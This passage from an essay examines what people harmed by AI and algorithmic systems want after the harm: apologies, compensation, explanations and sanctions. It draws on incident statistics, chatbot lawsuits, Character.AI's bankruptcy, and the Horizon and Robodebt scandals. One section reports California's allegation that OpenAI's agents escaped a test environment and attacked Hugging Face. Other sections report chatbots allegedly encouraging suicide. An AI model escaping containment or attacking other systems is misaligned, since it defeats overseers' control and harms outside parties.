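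| – statement by those responsible | 51% |
| – public outcry | 9% |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% |
| – investigation | 34% |
| – lawsuit | 17% |
| Remedy | 15% |
| – fine, ban, criminal charge or dismissal | 11% |
| – compensation | 6% |
| Reform | 28% |
| – content removed or product recalled | 11% |
| – system redesigned | 11% |
| – new law or policy | 7% |
| – product or feature discontinued | 4% |

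The first two headings cover more than their names suggest. Any public statement by the company counts as acknowledgment, even a denial, such as when Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. Attribution includes investigations that find nothing and undecided lawsuits. Somebody must therefore have admitted responsibility in well below 54% of incidents.

It is hard to say how far below, because people disagree about what counts as a denial. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two raters labelled the same 300 items. At least one of them saw a denial or defensive response in 42 items, but both did in only 15. They agreed far more often about financial remedies, which both saw in 29 of the 34 items where either did.

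Reform, which mostly protects future users, was nearly twice as common as remedy. Remedy also includes fines, which usually go to a government rather than to victims. The US government fined Facebook $5 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. By contrast, a court in Milan ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its autocomplete suggestions had damaged.

The 6% figure is a share of incidents, so the remaining 94% is not the share of injured people who went unpaid. Some incidents involved thousands of people but count only once. Others, such as a photo filter that critics called racist, left nobody with an obvious financial loss. Journalists also tend to miss private settlements and to cover surprising cases more than ordinary ones.

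Errors in coding the incidents add to the uncertainty. There were too many incidents to code by hand, so Xiao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to list who had done what and classify which of the ten responses had occurred, based on each summary and the linked articles. Its output matched human coding of 200 incidents 87% of the time on the responses and 79% of the time on who had made them.

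Such errors matter most for rare responses such as compensation. If the model mislabeled 3% of the incidents as having led to compensation, about 32 of the 65 cases it counted would be wrong. It may also have missed real payments. The true share of incidents with compensation could be 3% or 10%, but is very unlikely to be near half.

Harmed people had very little say in what companies did afterwards, but they did sue. By the paper's own counts, the people directly affected started lawsuits in up to 111 incidents, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than affected people did.

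### When everyone knows who built it

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined whether victims get better answers when they know which company to ask. It used another collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents in March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to mark official responses from the organisations that built or used the systems.

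A set of 163 news reports about 48 incidents included only five official statements that an organisation had volunteered. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or comments that a company gave when a journalist or regulator asked. In those comments, companies often blamed someone else. For example, after an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

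One organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all the incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was behind the system, most of them deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability.

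Those percentages are weak support for the conclusion because the responses to anonymous deepfakes came from people other than the culprits, so they measure outrage. The known companies volunteered little, which is stronger evidence but still limited, because the editors began marking responses only recently and could easily have missed some.

In 2023, parents in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of girls had circulated among high school students. The police could not recover any of the images. Unable to find the culprit, the parents expected the school to respond, even though the incident had happened in the summer, outside its control. The school acknowledged what had happened and promised to teach students about misuse of AI. Much of what the parents wanted was prevention, but they also wanted someone in authority to take the matter seriously.

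### Lawsuits over chatbots

Several of the most serious cases are now in American courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints against OpenAI from two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June, and Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents people harmed by technology, had filed about a dozen earlier complaints. A suit that California filed in November brings the total to about 27, and there may well be others.

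Tech Justice Law represents individuals or families in about 16 of these cases. Some concern deaths, and others concern people who survived but say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. A San Francisco court is handling many of the cases together, which saves time but may mean each family's story gets less attention.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice. A state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving what caused any particular death, so a bereaved family could see OpenAI lose and still have no finding about their own child.

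### What the families ask for

Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15 after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, and his family's complaint blames the chatbot. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), his father, Charbel Habib, remembers that his son hiked, painted and made films. He says that AI will help to cure cancer, then asks, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?"

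He is asking for an explanation and plainly also thinks the company should stop. He mentions neither money nor punishment. In the same press release, a lawyer for two other plaintiffs says that AI companies must be "held to account for their wrongdoing".

The press release is advocacy, so we should be careful about what we infer from it. Lawyers decide which of a client's words to publish, and a father who describes his son will win more sympathy than one who discusses damages. The claims in the three lawsuits suggest other aims. Wrongful death is a claim for money, but the lawsuits also allege manslaughter, a crime that only a prosecutor can charge, so the families or their lawyers evidently want condemnation too.

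In September 2025, two parents whose sons had died testified to a US Senate committee. Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had used ChatGPT before his suicide, said he hoped that speaking out would spare other families. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died at 14 after intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She told the senators that she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company had claimed they were trade secrets.

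Both parents were suing at the time, so their testimony was not independent of their cases. But Garcia's complaint about the messages is hard to explain as a demand for money or for safer products. Engineers could study the messages and improve the chatbot without showing them to her. She wanted to know what her son had said, much as Mike Low valued learning what his daughter did in her last minutes on September 11.

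### Sympathy without admission

In 2016, Microsoft said it was "deeply sorry" after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically absurd images, including racially diverse Nazis, and Google admitted that they were inaccurate. Richards and colleagues point out that Google did not quite apologise, and that neither company explained in its response exactly what it had learned.

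A company has more to lose by admitting anything after a death. When Garcia sued, Character.AI said it was heartbroken and offered its condolences. OpenAI expressed its deepest sympathies to the Raine family. In November 2025, it told the court that Adam's death, to the extent that it could be attributed to any cause, was due to his misuse of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer called the filing disturbing.

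OpenAI may sincerely regret the death and believe that it isn't to blame. But the family received both messages, and the denial of blame changes how the regret sounds. Sympathy alone did little for the participants in Robbennolt's cyclist experiment, and OpenAI accompanied its sympathy with an argument that the boy had broken the rules.

Admitting a fault costs a company more when more people are suing it. Suppose that admitting a fault in the chatbot would cost the company an extra $2 million in one family's case. If 16 plaintiffs can use the same admission, it could cost $32 million. A company that has harmed many people therefore has more reason to withhold an answer from each of them than a company that has harmed one person.

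Small claims tribunals can sometimes give people a public finding as well as money, through a process simple enough to use without a lawyer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which a Canadian tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument in a public decision and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812.

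### A company that may no longer be there

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Garcia's suit against Character.AI, its founders and Google ended in a settlement, so she never got a verdict. The terms are private, and outsiders cannot tell how much the companies paid, whether anyone admitted anything, or whether Garcia has now read the messages.

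On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company also blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy cannot be attributed to bereaved families' lawsuits alone.

The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) sets out a plan to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. In such a sale, the buyer gets the software without taking on responsibility for what happened before the sale. Anyone the company still owes money has to seek payment from the proceeds, along with its other creditors. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December.

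Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI owes more than $50 million. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. If the company raised nothing else, its creditors would recover at most 40 cents on the dollar on average, before bankruptcy costs. Some creditors may also have the right to be paid first. Insurance or further sales could increase what creditors recover, and Google, a defendant in Garcia's case, can still pay its own debts.

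Oregon and other states asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers (Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). That helps future users of the chatbots. But a family still waiting for an explanation would have a harder time getting one, because a bankruptcy court's main task is to distribute money and the company may soon have no staff to ask.

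The founders who made the original decisions had already left the company. Harrison Dupré reports that both went to Google in 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion, and that one now works at OpenAI. They could still tell a family why they released the product. If a settlement is to include an explanation, the family should insist on getting it before the company pays, while someone still has to give it.

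### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of how OpenAI tested its models. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with rights that everyone shares.

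California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI had built dangerous models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. The agents looked like the culprits here, much as the chatbot does in the daughter's case, but Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". If he can prove his claims about OpenAI, there is no responsibility gap, because people made careless decisions before the agents did anything.

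Bonta is an elected politician, and the court has not yet tested his accusation. OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer. That may be true and would matter greatly for the public, but it does not address the accusation about July.

A victory would still not help the families directly, because the court would be judging an attack on a technology company, not anyone's death. It might help them indirectly if the state's lawyers uncovered documents about how OpenAI weighed safety against speed.

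### The Post Office's Horizon software

The chatbot cases are too recent to show what people want years after a response, but the Horizon case is much older. Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for it, in 1999. Software errors made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran them, make up the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from Horizon, most of them in cases the Post Office brought.

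Like the daughter, the sub-postmasters could not see the evidence they needed. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

In December 2019, the Post Office settled a lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million and apologised, accepting that it had "got things wrong" with some of them. Legal costs took most of the money, leaving each claimant roughly £20,000. Five days later, the judge published his finding that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law clearing hundreds more people. Payments under later schemes had exceeded £1 billion by mid-2025.

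Alan Bates, who led the lawsuit against the Post Office, turned down an honour in 2023 because Paula Vennells, its former chief executive, still held one. More than a million people signed a petition for Vennells to lose hers, and the King removed it in February 2024. Bates accepted a knighthood that June. Taking an honour from a retired executive compensates nobody and makes no software safer, so this is a fairly pure example of people wanting condemnation. But most of those who signed were not victims, and Bates had not yet settled his own claim for compensation.

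Apologies had a mixed reception. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. A Post Office manager had called her conviction "brilliant news" in an email. He did not apologise for this until 2024, when a public inquiry had obtained the email and was questioning him. Misra told the BBC that she did not accept his apology and that the Post Office's people should apologise to her youngest son.

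The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and he criticised the payment schemes. He also recommended that the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu set up a restorative justice programme, which suggests he did not think money was enough. At that point, the police had not charged anyone at the Post Office or Fujitsu.

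### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was a much simpler system. From 2015, an Australian government department compared the income people on benefits had reported with their annual tax records. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back when the result didn't match what they had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was out of work. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counted A$1,000 as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. She then had to prove this was wrong, often with payslips that were several years old.

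In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It announced A$721 million in refunds the following May. In June 2020, the prime minister, Scott Morrison, told parliament that he "would apologise for any hurt or harm", without saying what the government had done wrong. That November, the government settled a class action by agreeing to pay a further A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability. This was less than A$300 for each of about 400,000 people, before legal costs.

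A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, gave the fullest account of the scheme only in July 2023, after the people affected had got their refunds. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. Morrison rejected the commission's findings about him, which is unlikely to have made his earlier apology more convincing.

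The commission also referred several people for possible further action. In 2024, the government's employment watchdog found that 12 officials had broken its code of conduct, though it could not penalise those who had left. When the national anti-corruption agency declined to investigate six people the commission had referred to it, the official who oversees the agency received nearly 900 complaints. The agency agreed to investigate in February 2025.

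The people who complained could not have expected any money from such an investigation. Not all of them were victims, and some may have wanted to deter future ministers and officials. Still, their reaction suggests that many people thought the matter wasn't closed, even after refunds, compensation and a detailed public report.

### What came first, and what people still wanted

| Response | Horizon | Robodebt |
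|---|---|---|
| First court finding or concession | December 2019 | November 2019 |
| First apology from the top | December 2019 | June 2020 |
| First compensation settlement | December 2019, £57.75 million | November 2020, A$112 million |
| Public inquiry's report | July 2025, first volume | July 2023 |
| First notable sanction | February 2024, loss of an honour | September 2024, findings against 12 officials |
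| Later money | More than £1 billion by mid-2025 | September 2025, a further A$475 million agreed |

In both cases, people received an apology and some money before they had the full story. The Robodebt claimants' lawyers later used evidence from the royal commission to reopen their case, and the second settlement was more than four times as large as the first. People who settle before they know what happened may accept far too little. This gives the daughter a practical reason to want an explanation first, apart from any value it has in itself.

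It also makes the two scandals less useful as a test of what people want once they have enough money. Some victims who kept demanding the truth after the first payments may have reasonably hoped that it would bring larger ones. New Zealand's complaints are clearer evidence because the official who handled them could not award damages.

The scandals also differ from the daughter's case because the sub-postmasters and the people Robodebt pursued for debts had been accused of taking money that was not theirs, so an official finding cleared their names. Nobody has accused her father of anything. In both scandals, people in charge ignored warnings for years, so the comparison is useful for the careless chatbot company but hardly for the careful one.

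Cases like these can establish that some people still want an explanation, a sincere apology or a sanction after they have been paid, but not how many do. We know about Horizon largely because a few sub-postmasters refused to give up, so the people we hear from are the ones who cared most. About 10,000 people were eligible for payments, and most of them have never spoken in public. They may have wanted everything Bates wanted, or they may have taken the money and been glad to stop thinking about the Post Office.
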